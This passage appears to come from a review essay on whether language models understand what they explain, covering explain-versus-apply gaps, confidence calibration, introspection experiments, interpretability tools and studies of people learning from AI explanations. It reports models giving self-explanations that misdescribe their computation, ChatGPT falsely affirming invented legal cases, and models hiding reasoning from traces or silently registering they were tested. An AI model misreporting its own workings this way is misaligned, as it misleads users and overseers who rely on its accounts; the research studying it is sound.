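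The equal totals are misleading because the successes often came in different cases. The paper's table shows that GPT-5-mini described a correct strategy without carrying it out in 14.8% of cases, or four of 27. It therefore described seven correct strategies but followed through on only three. In four other cases, it acted correctly without having described the strategy correctly. Comparing the two averages can therefore hide cases where a model fails to use the particular thing it has explained, which the potemkin rate is meant to reveal.

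### Is the gap built into the models?

Some researchers think that more training will not close the gap. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) starts with a simple example. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that 9.11 was larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21 instead of −0.79. When asked how to compare decimals, it correctly explained how to line up the decimal points and compare digits from left to right. It used the same two numbers as its worked example and compared them correctly.

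Zhang calls this a computational split-brain syndrome and attributes it to three features of how language models work. First, a model represents a symbol by a kind of average over the contexts in which it occurs, so the use of 9.11 for a software version that comes after 9.9 interferes with its use as a decimal. Second, the parts of the network that produce the result of a calculation can only approximate it from patterns, not compute it exactly. Third, a model learns by predicting the next word, so instructions for comparing decimals and an actual comparison are just two pieces of text to it, and nothing makes it use the instructions to make the comparison.

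The third claim would best explain the gap between explaining a concept and applying it. A model could still learn to connect instructions with actions because this makes prediction easier, even though the training task does not require it. Othello-GPT, for example, formed an internal board without being trained to do so. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that next-word prediction does not prove that a model only manipulates symbols, since current models generalise systematically and reason in several steps within limited domains. Beckmann and Queloz take an intermediate view. They find structures in models that resemble parts of human understanding, but these are spread over a "motley mix of mechanisms" because a model does not need to find one simple rule that covers everything. On that view, the mechanisms for explaining and applying a concept may overlap for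 some concepts and not for others.

The second claim depends on making the model answer at once. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of calculation before it produces each word. If it writes down intermediate steps, it can use them as input for the next ones. For example, to multiply 23 by 17, it can write that 23 × 10 is 230 and 23 × 7 is 161, then add them to get 391. Zhang cites a proof that writing enough steps allows such a network to solve problems it could not solve in one go, but regards this as a workaround that leaves the limitation in place. The paper explicitly limits its analysis to models without tools or written reasoning, but predicts that reasoning models will probably face similar constraints.

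That prediction has held up poorly. In July 2025, reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, writing their proofs in ordinary language. The contest's markers graded Google DeepMind's proofs, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. Because the problems were new, the models could not simply have copied their proofs. A proof also requires more than a fluent description of a method, so the models must have applied definitions and rules correctly through long arguments.

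Zhang could reply that the analysis does not cover these systems because they write out their reasoning. That would preserve the narrow claim but make it much less interesting, because the strongest models people use also write out their reasoning. We also do not say that someone fails to understand multiplication because she needs paper for large numbers. The proofs rule out the claim that a language model cannot, in principle, carry out what it can explain, but they do not show that the gap has closed. Neither model solved the sixth problem, and a model that can solve an Olympiad problem may still misapply a simple concept when it answers quickly.

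### Right for the wrong reason

A model can explain an action well but fail to carry it out, or carry it out successfully but explain it badly. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 make a series of changes to a system, explain why each should help, and then see the result. GPT-5.2 served as a check.

In one experiment, a model tried to make programs run faster by giving hints to the compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor. The model was given only a few rough measurements of what the processor was doing. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but the measurement named in its explanation moved as predicted only 41% of the time. For one program, it recommended processing several numbers at once, explaining that the processor would then find the data it needed in its fast memory more often.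 The program sped up by as much as 1.3%, but the processor still failed to find its data there about 22.2% of the time, so the speedup must have come from something else.

In the other experiment, the model adjusted the settings for training a small image classifier and could see directly how training was going. Its explanations were correct 90% of the time here, but its changes helped only 60% of the time. For example, it correctly diagnosed that switching to a different training method had made training unstable. To fix this, it limited the size of the adjustments made during training, but the classifier's error measure on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

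These percentages give the minimum share of cases in which a change worked but its explanation failed, or the reverse. If 72% of the compiler changes worked and only 41% of the explanations held, at least 31% of the changes worked even though their explanations failed. In the training experiment, at least 30% of the changes failed even though their explanations held.

The training case is a clear failure of mechanistic understanding. The model could say what was wrong, but its remedy wouldn't fix it, like a plumber who correctly hears that the flapper is leaking and then replaces the float. The compiler case is harder to judge. Chacón Sartori counts an explanation as correct if the measurement it names moves in the predicted direction, so a correct explanation that names something nobody measured would count as wrong, and a false one could count as right by coincidence. He estimates that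 this could shift the percentages by 10 to 15 points.

He also points out that the two experiments differ in more than how much the model could see. It had 12 possible changes in one and 24 in the other, and programmers have written down advice about compilers for decades. Success also depended on the set-up. In a side experiment that varied how many earlier results the model could see, its average success rate never rose above 33.3%. Despite these problems, the experiments support the more modest finding that neither a good explanation nor a good action guaranteed the other. GPT-4 had likewise chosen a working pulley system but given an invented reason.

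With longer reasoning, the share of cases in which the model's actions did not match its words fell from 50% to 20%, but the standard model still achieved the greatest speed-up. Chacón Sartori suggests that longer reasoning made the model more cautious and less willing to try things it could not justify.

### When a good explanation is no evidence

Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to build their explanations from what they knew. Their explanations stopped where their knowledge did, and anyone listening could have noticed this too. People who explain something well also tend to be able to use it. *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) cites a 1989 study by Chi and colleagues of students working through solved problems. Students who related the steps to general principles gained knowledge they could use on later problems, and they needed to look back at the examples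 less.

A language model can explain how a zipper works by drawing on accounts in its training text, even if it could not work out what would happen if every second tooth were missing. Asking it for an explanation, a test that people fail, may therefore not reveal whether it understands. The gap appears only when someone asks it to apply what it has said. Chacón Sartori compares this with a master craftsman who knows where to strike the chisel but cannot say why. We can at least tell that the craftsman has no explanation, because he does not offer one as the model always does.

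The difference between people and models is one of degree. People can recite too, and someone who confidently holds a false theory may explain it without noticing any gap. The potemkin benchmark required definitions, which are much easier to memorise than the step-by-step causal explanations that Rozenblit and Keil asked for. No study has given people and models the same devices to explain and then the same faults to diagnose, so the size of the difference is unknown. It should shrink when the mechanism is unfamiliar, because a model's mistakes in explaining it will then be evidence about its understanding, if the reader can recognise them.

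An explanation can also help a model without exposing any gap. The explanation becomes part of the text the model continues from, much as *KLEAR* supplied the knowledge before asking the question. So a good answer given just after an explanation does not show how the model will do in another conversation, where it has not explained anything first.

Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot understands a toilet cistern should ask it to predict the effects of faults as well as explain how the cistern flushes. For example, she could ask what would happen if someone cut off the overflow tube below the level at which the float shuts the valve. Water would keep running into the bowl, because the float could never rise far enough to shut the valve. The model might have read about this fault, so she should try several, including some that never occur in practice.

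## What models report about their own knowledge and their own workings

If a model cannot describe what happens when someone shortens a cistern's overflow tube, it lacks some knowledge of cisterns. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth only if the model also rates its knowledge of cisterns too highly.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Confidence can be wrong in two ways, which Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, keep apart. It can be badly calibrated, or it can have low metacognitive sensitivity, which means that it does not separate right answers from wrong ones well. (Metacognition means monitoring and managing one's own thinking.)

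Suppose three models each answer ten questions about household devices, get six right and state how sure they are of each answer.

| Model | Confidence in six right answers | Confidence in four wrong answers | Calibration error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for all | 60% for all | 0 points | 0.50 |
| B | 95% for all | 85% for all | 37 points | 1.00 |
| C | 95% for four, 85% for two | 95% for one, 85% for three | 30 points | 0.71 |

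We calculate the calibration error by grouping the answers by stated confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Model C gave five answers at 95% confidence and got four right, a gap of 15 points. It gave another five at 85% and got two right, a gap of 45 points. Its calibration error is therefore 30 points.

To measure sensitivity, we pair each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 24 pairs, and count how often the right answer has the higher confidence. A tie counts as half. For Model C, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in ten and lower confidence in two, so the score is 17/24, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

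Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Model B has the worst calibration and is the most useful, because discarding the answers it gives with 85% confidence removes all the wrong answers and none of the right ones. In a real example from Steyvers and Peters, GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had a sensitivity of 0.778 on a multiple-choice test and was overconfident.

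Rozenblit and Keil's procedure mainly concerns calibration. A fall in ratings suggests that people had overrated their understanding overall, but it doesn't show whether they were right to think they understood can openers better than zippers.

Sensitivity scores also depend on how good a model is at the task itself. Psychologists correct for this with a ratio,

M-ratio = meta-*d*′ / *d*′,

where *d*′ measures how well someone tells right options from wrong ones, and meta-*d*′ measures how well their confidence tells their own right answers from their wrong ones, on the same scale. A ratio of 1 means that confidence makes full use of the information behind the answers. With a *d*′ of 1.5 and a meta-*d*′ of 1.2, the ratio is 0.8, so some of that information never reached the confidence judgment.

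### Do models overrate what they know?

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research in which models were overconfident on most tasks, though underconfident on one coaching task. Their sensitivity, meaning how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was generally weak to moderate. In debates that only one side could win, models on both sides were highly confident. Some commercial models showed greater sensitivity than people on tasks such as predicting American football games, but these experiments tended to be small, often with fewer than 50 examples.

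The finding closest to the human illusion comes from Cash and colleagues. Their models, unlike the people in the study, had trouble adjusting their confidence after a task to reflect how they had done. Someone who tries to explain a zipper and fails usually notices and lowers her rating of her own understanding. A model might write an equally bad explanation and keep its rating the same, which would make the same error more persistent.

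Better reasoning does not reliably bring better self-assessment. Leading models predicted their own success better than chance, but their predictions did not improve as they became familiar with a task, and reasoning models' predictions were no better than those of other models. In a study of digit puzzles, long reasoning traces helped models find the answers but made it harder for them to judge whether those answers were right.

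Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers measure confidence. They can ask the model for a number or read the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Steyvers and Peters report that the probabilities are usually more sensitive. When models gave a number from 0 to 100, more than three-quarters of their responses fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better. Liu and colleagues quote M-ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence and 0.85 to 1.05 for probabilities. The range for stated confidence comes from a group that included leading commercial models, while the range for probabilities comes from small open models, so the method of measurement may not explain the whole difference.

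### What is hard for models in general

A language model can predict its own success well without any information specific to itself. For example, it might predict that it can name the capital of France but not the winner of a village chess tournament in 1931. Both predictions are probably right, and they would be just as right about any other language model.

To test what models know about their own abilities, Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models from seven developers whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. The models replied yes or no and attempted the questions. In a general-knowledge test, for example, Moran and Whiting removed the Wikipedia passage that normally comes with each question and asked the model whether it could answer without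 it.

Moran and Whiting then compared the models two at a time. If Claude reports that it can answer a question and Gemini reports that it cannot, Claude should do better on that question, provided each is describing its own ability. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the more confident model always does better, 0 if confidence makes no difference and −1 if the more confident model always does worse. The average was 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for Olympiad-style mathematics and 0.072 for another set of mathematics problems.

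Even these figures overstate how well models know what they can answer. A strong model that says yes to everything and a weak one that says no to everything would together produce a positive tau, although neither can tell which questions it can answer. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except the second mathematics set.

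That exception came from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it in their traces, then reported how it had gone. Moran and Whiting regard this as bypassing self-knowledge, and it does not show that the model knew beforehand whether it could solve the problem. But Rozenblit and Keil's participants also found out what they knew about zippers by attempting the task, and a user deciding whether to rely on an answer is better off with a model that has tried the problem.

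The models largely agreed on which general-knowledge questions looked hard, but their judgments predicted actual difficulty poorly. The correlation between judged and actual difficulty was 0.59 across all the questions and 0.23 on those that divided the models, where a prediction would have been most useful. Moran and Whiting suggest that the models judged by surface features such as length and vocabulary.

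A single yes or no is a crude measure, so Moran and Whiting also asked some models the same question 20 times and counted the yeses. The pooled opinion of all the models usually predicted a model's success better than its own repeated judgment did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the sensitivity scores were 0.750 for the pooled opinion and 0.622 for its own judgment. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple statistical program predicted better than the model, using the question and counts of words such as "maybe" and "stuck" in the model's reasoning. Unlike the model, the program had learned from marked answers, so the comparison was not quite fair. Still, the reasoning evidently contained signs of trouble that the final yes or no did not reflect.

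The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence. A yes can mean 55% sure or 99% sure, so two models may have different and accurate estimates of their own chances and still give the same reply. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also no longer the strongest. The study does establish that a model's yes should not be taken as information about that model until someone has checked that other models' yeses don't predict its performance just as well.

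### Putting a model through the human procedure

No published study appears to have asked a language model to rate its understanding of a device, explain the device and then rate its understanding again. The closest is *Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025), in which a model writes about a topic, turns its text into questions and answers, and then has to answer the questions. This can reveal a gap between explaining and applying knowledge, but not an illusion of understanding, because the model never rates itself.

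The human procedure would not work well in a single conversation, because the first rating would stay in the model's context and the model might repeat it for consistency. Each rating should therefore come from a fresh conversation. In one, the model rates its understanding of a lock. In another, it explains the lock and then gives its only rating, with the explanation still in context because the model would otherwise have no record of having tried. This improves on the human version, since one person cannot give both ratings independently.

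Two further conversations would help show what a change in rating means. In one, the model would read another model's explanation of the lock before rating itself, to test whether any explanation has the same effect as its own. In the other, it would explain a lock and then rate its understanding of speedometers, because Meyers and colleagues found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that people lowered their ratings for unrelated things too. If the model's rating for speedometers falls as much as its rating for locks, it has probably just become more modest in general.

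The ratings also need to measure something a tester can check. A point on a seven-point scale has no correct value, but a model can predict how many of ten questions about faults it will answer correctly. Suppose it predicts nine before explaining and seven afterwards, then gets five right in a separate conversation. It first overestimated its score by four, and explaining halved the error. The questions should require the model to apply its knowledge, because it could recite a perfect explanation of how a lock works and still be no help with a jammed one.

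People who know the devices should score the explanations without seeing the ratings. A model that scores its own explanations, or those of a closely related model, may miss mistakes it would make itself.

Imitation is the hardest explanation to rule out. Language models are trained on text about the illusion of explanatory depth, and one that recognises the experiment may lower its rating because people do. Using devices that are less famous than zippers, or that the tester has altered, would make this less likely. But the best check is to include some devices that the model explains well. A model copying the human result should lower its ratings for these too, whereas one judging its own explanations should lower only its ratings for the devices it explained badly. The tester could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, how much people's ratings usually fall for each device. If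 the model's own ratings fall by the same amounts regardless of how good its explanations are, it is probably repeating its training text.

Reasoning models also complicate the first rating, because they may draft the explanation in their traces before giving the rating. The rating would then already reflect an attempt, and the later explanation would have no illusion left to expose. The tester should run the experiment with and without a reasoning trace, if the model allows it. An unchanged rating is not a bad sign if the model explains the lock correctly and answers the fault questions.

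### How a model said it added 36 and 59

Unlike a rating of how well a model can do something, a self-explanation describes how the model did it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and compared this computation with the model's own explanation.

The model calculated the sum in two ways at once. One estimated the total at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

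When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the 6 and the 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it gives the right answer, but the tracing showed no sign that the model had used it.

The tracing gives only a partial picture, but the researchers also tested part of it by intervening in the model. The component that adds a 6 and a 9 is also active when the model works out the year of a journal from its volume number. When they replaced it with the component that adds two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the original component was doing the addition, as they had thought.

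They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights made its answers better. Training did not require the explanation to match the method. People are similar to some extent. Nobody can report what their brain does when they remember that 6 and 9 make 15, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often make up reasons for their own behaviour. The question was also ambiguous, since someone asked how they got 95 might reasonably show how to get it.

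Some self-explanations are easier to check than others. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) had small models classify texts and then pick out the words that had determined the classification. Their choices agreed well with people's, but this did not guarantee that they reflected how the models had decided. The models could also rewrite a text to change its classification. These rewrites were sometimes very faithful, and a tester can check each one by giving it back to the model and seeing whether the classification changes.

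### Can a model look inward?

Models did better in other experiments. Liu and colleagues describe one by Cash and Oppenheimer, who found that GPT-5 could report how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision about as well as people can, but GPT-4o could not. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using random weights. A model might learn, for instance, to count the price of a flat three times as heavily as its size. The models reported their weights accurately, and they could not have inferred them from what a sensible buyer would want, because the weights were random. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than another model given the same information about them.

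In the best-known experiment, from 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic told Claude models that a researcher might insert a "thought" into their minds. On some trials, he then added a pattern representing a concept to the model's internal activity. The models sometimes detected the insertion, and they seldom reported a thought when he hadn't inserted one.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that results like these fall short of introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two conditions. First, the report must depend on something inside the model that nobody could work out from the input alone, which they call privileged access. Second, the model must represent its own representations, for example by recording that an answer was a guess. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity passes a certain level would be accurate, but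 it would not meet the second condition.

Singh and colleagues applied the first condition to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity and shown the model some examples from each group. The model could often say which group a new sentence belonged to. But the sentences described good and bad behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her, so the model may have told the groups apart by the meaning of the sentences. When Singh and colleagues trained the sorting program on shuffled labels, so that the groups no longer followed meaning, the model did little better than if it had always named the larger group. In another version, where the groups came from the main pattern of variation in the model's activity, a simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well as the model.

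This removes that experiment's evidence for privileged access but doesn't show that models lack such access. Liu and colleagues cite research suggesting that models can report on only a small part of their internal activity, and a grouping based on shuffled labels could easily fall outside that part.

Singh and colleagues then repeated Lindsey's experiment but added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone and began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell trials with inserted thoughts from untouched trials, as Claude had, but they also frequently reported inserted thoughts when only the prompt had been changed. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The models had probably noticed something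 unusual without recognizing it as a change to their internal activity.

The experiment did not include the Claude model that Lindsey had tested, because nobody outside Anthropic can use it, so that model might have passed. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models are incapable of introspection. Their second condition is also stricter than most users need. A car's oil light is useful if it comes on when the oil is low, even though it contains no representation of a representation. The important test of a self-explanation is whether it changes when the process it describes changes, and the addition case shows that a model can fail this test even on a very simple sum.

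### Is it an explanation at all?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that models cannot explain how they produce their answers. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation would have to draw on the training data, the weights or the internal activity that produced the answer. Sarkar argues that if the model has no access to these when it writes the explanation, the text cannot reflect them. He calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe.

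Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who submitted a brief with cases invented by ChatGPT. When one of them asked whether a case was real, ChatGPT replied that it was and that he could find it in legal databases. Sarkar proposes that chatbots should warn users that they cannot explain their own behaviour, and offer arguments for and against the answer instead.

The argument depends on the claim that a model has no access to what it did before, which is too strong when the explanation comes in the same conversation. In the usual design of a language model, the calculations for each new word can use the internal results from earlier words as well as the words themselves, though the model may not make use of those results. Plunkett's and Binder's experiments also suggest that models can learn to report some things about themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that self-explanations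 helped other models predict what a model would do, which they should not have done if they had no connection with the process.

Another reply is that most people who ask for an explanation want to know why the answer is right. The model's account of carrying the 1 soundly justifies the answer 95, and anyone can check it by hand, even though it is a false description of what the model did. Sarkar accepts much of this. He points out that people rarely explain their own behaviour by describing their brain activity, and that someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula needs to know how the formula works more than how the model produced it. He also thinks that exoplanations can help users to think critically, as long as nobody presents them as reports on the model.

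The two sides disagree less than the title suggests, and which of them is right depends on what the reader wants to do with the account. The process does not matter if she only wants to know whether 36 and 59 make 95, but it matters a great deal if she is deciding whether to trust the model with 3,648 + 5,975. Someone who carries correctly will get 9,623, whereas a rough total near 9,600 and a last digit of 3 would fit 9,593 and 9,613 just as well. The model may have other methods for longer sums, but the reader cannot tell from its account of the short one that it might need them.

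The lawyer could not have used ChatGPT's reply as a justification either, unless he checked it. A search of the databases it mentioned would have shown that the cases did not exist. A justification can be sound without describing how the system reached its answer, but the reader has to judge it on its merits and should not trust it more because it came from that system.

### Checking from the inside

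Researchers settled the addition case by looking inside the model, and it would be convenient to check every self-explanation this way. They have become more interested in doing so as models have begun to write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the steps into its reasoning trace. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

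According to the same update, from December 2026, Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work. It now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding out why models misbehave and catching them when they do. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey says that improving, evaluating and deploying tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly is more urgent because traces may become less revealing.

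In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present one such tool. They train two copies of a model together, one to describe a piece of internal activity in words and the other to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had represented that it was being tested but had not said so, information that a self-explanation would have left out.

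But this tool's output is also fluent text about a hidden process. Its training rewards a good reconstruction but does not directly reward a true description, so a description could read well and still mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings by other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed with it. Anyone using the tool to check a self-explanation would need to do the same.

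A narrower method looks for particular concepts partway through the calculation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved tool for this, which they say detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they present the work as preliminary. If a model's explanation is that it found the capital of Texas by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, a tester could look for "Texas" in the middle of the calculation. Finding it would support the explanation but not prove it, because a concept can be present without affecting the answer. The tester would also have to change the concept and see whether the answer changed, as Anthropic's researchers did with the journal's year.

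Some researchers still hope for complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons in even the largest models now make sense to a person who studies them, and that earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of design flaws that engineers have since fixed. If he is right, checking a model's explanation of itself will become easier, but it will take more than a list of what each neuron responds to. Someone would still have to find out how the neurons act on one another to produce a particular answer.

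For now, researchers who can access and intervene on a model's internals can use these tools to settle specific claims, such as whether the model carried the 1 or noticed that it was being tested. The tools are much less help with a page of reasons for a medical diagnosis, where hundreds of steps may have contributed. They also cannot show whether the diagnosis is correct, which has to be checked by someone who knows medicine or by testing the patient.

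## How well people understand after reading an AI's explanation

Most people who use a language model cannot look inside it, so they have to rely on its explanations. After reading one, they may feel that they understand how a zipper works, or why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers have tested both kinds of understanding and found that people often felt they understood more than they could show.

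### Students explain ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) asked students how well they understood the chatbot itself. They analysed answers from 170 high school and university students recruited in the spring of 2023, excluding computer science majors. The students learned to use Rozenblit and Keil's seven-point scale from sample explanations of a bow, then rated their understanding of how ChatGPT works. They also rated how likely they were to submit its ready-made text in an assignment, and how morally acceptable this was. Next, 80 of them explained step by step how ChatGPT produces its responses, while the other 90 read a university's warning against using such text. All the students then repeated the three ratings.

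Students who explained how ChatGPT works lowered their ratings of their understanding, as people do after explaining how a zipper works. Students who read the warning raised theirs, although it did not cover how ChatGPT works. The warning was that submitting generated text is fraud, that the text may cite sources that do not exist, and that software would probably detect it. The changes in the two groups differed by a Cohen's *d* of about 0.7, based on the paper's test statistic. Some of that difference comes from the rise in the second group, so explaining alone had a smaller effect.

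Elsayed and Verheyen suggest two reasons for the rise. The students may have thought they were supposed to understand ChatGPT better after reading about it, or they may have confused knowing more about ChatGPT with knowing how it works. The other group's explanations give some support to the second reason. About 36% of them described what ChatGPT does or how to use it, such as "I ask it questions and it answers me". Some students may therefore have accurately rated this functional understanding instead of their understanding of how ChatGPT works, despite the training with the bow.

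Neither task changed how willing students were to submit ChatGPT's text. Changes in rated understanding did not predict changes in willingness either, although students who rated their understanding higher at the start had been more willing (a correlation of 0.40). That correlation may exist because frequent users of ChatGPT both feel that they understand it and are comfortable submitting its text. Willingness also started at only 2.90 out of 7, so it had little room to fall. And students can judge whether an essay is good enough to pass without knowing how ChatGPT wrote it.

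### Asking a chatbot how a zipper works

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, tested what people learn from a chatbot about topics other than the chatbot itself. They gave 102 university students four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work. ChatGPT had written a detailed explanation for each question in advance. One group obtained these explanations by questioning a customised version of ChatGPT, a second read the same texts on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third received no explanations. The students then predicted, on a seven-point scale, how good an explanation they could give, wrote the explanation, and rated it.

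The chatbot group's ratings fell the most between the prediction and the finished explanation, by 0.54 points more than those of students who read the texts directly and 0.90 points more than those of students who received nothing. The first figure has a standard error of 0.25, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to a full point. The chatbot group also wrote shorter explanations than the students who read the texts directly, and their explanations were less accurate, according to *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint about the experiment.

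The chatbot group's ratings could have fallen further because those students learned less and then explained badly, even if both groups had made the same predictions. The larger fall therefore does not prove that the chatbot made students more confident. Either way, the chatbot group did not foresee how poor their explanations would be. It is less clear why they learned less from the same texts. They had to ask for the explanations, and they knew that ChatGPT had supplied them. A student who knows she can ask again may read less carefully, or the effort of questioning the chatbot may distract her from the answer. Adding a group that read the texts directly but knew that ChatGPT had written them would help separate these possibilities.

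Search engines have a similar effect on confidence. In nine experiments published in 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that people who search online come to count information on the internet as their own knowledge. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching, so the content of the explanations cannot account for the difference. However, *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a dissertation with nine experiments on explanations, translations and word searches, concludes that whether searching inflates confidence depends on the cues people encounter while they search.

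People in these experiments may have been rating what they could find out. A writer for the British Psychological Society looked up why golf balls have dimples and did not feel like an authority on American food afterwards. But the search was a reminder that anyone with a phone could soon know a lot about American food. If participants were thinking the same way, their higher ratings would not be mistaken. However, *Too humble for words* describes evidence that people rate their ability to answer factual questions *without* the internet more highly when they have access to it, which counts against this reading. The paper suggests that the original illusion of explanatory depth probably also comes from confusing what other people know with what we know ourselves.

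Searching can also make people more confident in wrong answers. In a 2008 experiment, *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, people answered health questions before and after searching the web. The share of wrong answers in which they were confident or very confident rose from 55.3% to 82.0%, and the share for right answers rose from 61.6% to 95.5%. Confidence was therefore a slightly better sign of a right answer after the search, but people who answered wrongly were much less likely to doubt themselves.

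A highly rated explanation may not help people learn. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people tried to learn a problem-solving strategy, some of them with explanations written by a language model. Other models had rated these explanations highly, but learners who read them did no better than those who worked out the strategy for themselves. Short expert explanations that stuck to the main rule did help learners who had started well. These comparisons were exploratory and involved subgroups, but they suggest that the models' explanations were too complicated for the task. The rating criteria did not penalise complexity.

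This is a reason to be cautious about studies that collect only ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people interpreted charts that explain how AI systems work, with and without a language model's commentary. They generally felt that they understood the charts better with the commentary, and the increase was about the same for people with and without a master's degree. The commentary may well have helped them understand, but their ratings could have risen in the same way if it had only reassured them.

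### Lenders and a loan program

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested understanding by asking people to predict what a program would do. Participants played private lenders on a website where strangers request loans. The program estimated the risk that each borrower would miss a payment, and a table showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. For example, having three or more dependants had lowered one borrower's estimated risk by seven percentage points from the average of 32%.

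These figures are Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a result fairly among the things that contributed to it. Suppose the program would estimate a borrower's risk at 32% with no information about her, 42% given only her bad credit record, 37% given only that she lived in the country, and 62% given both. Her credit record adds 10 points if considered first and 25 if considered second, so its Shapley value is the average, 17.5. Living in the country adds 5 or 20 points, so its value is 12.5. The two values add up to the full 30-point rise.

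Living in the country matters much more for borrowers with bad credit records. The explanation is correct for this borrower, but a lender who sees only the 12.5 might conclude that living in the country always adds about that much. Participants in the study made similar mistakes. Some, for instance, concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, without noticing that another fact, such as gender, also affected the estimate.

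Chromik and colleagues ran the study with 107 online workers and 40 people supervised by a moderator. All rated their understanding several times on a seven-point scale. The table gives the average ratings.

| Stage | 40 supervised participants | 107 online participants |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the program's estimates alone | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
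| After describing how the program works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its estimates | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The prediction test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which of five ranges the program's estimate for a borrower would fall in. In the other two, they picked the borrower with the highest or lowest risk from a group of three. Random guessing would get an average of about 1.9 right. The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both had learned only a little.

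Writing a description lowered the supervised group's ratings but made little difference to the online group's. The supervised participants had spent longer exploring the explanations, and they spent about 11 minutes on the description, compared with less than seven for the online group. Chromik and colleagues think explaining exposes gaps in people's knowledge only if they put in some effort. This is plausible, but the researchers also recruited the two groups differently.

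Everyone who took the test had already seen the explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations improved predictions. The online group felt they understood the program better after exploring the explanations, but then did poorly on the test. These findings can both be true because a rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the facts about a borrower. Someone could know that credit records matter most without being able to place an estimate in the right range.

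### Highlighting the wrong part of a graph

Chromik's participants had explanations that described each estimate accurately. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an explanation is partly wrong. They showed 200 people line graphs that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The lines varied at random, but the researchers had added a peak to each line in Class A and a valley to each line in Class B. The lines had many other peaks and valleys, so participants needed a coloured highlight to find the added one. The highlight didn't show which class the line belonged to.

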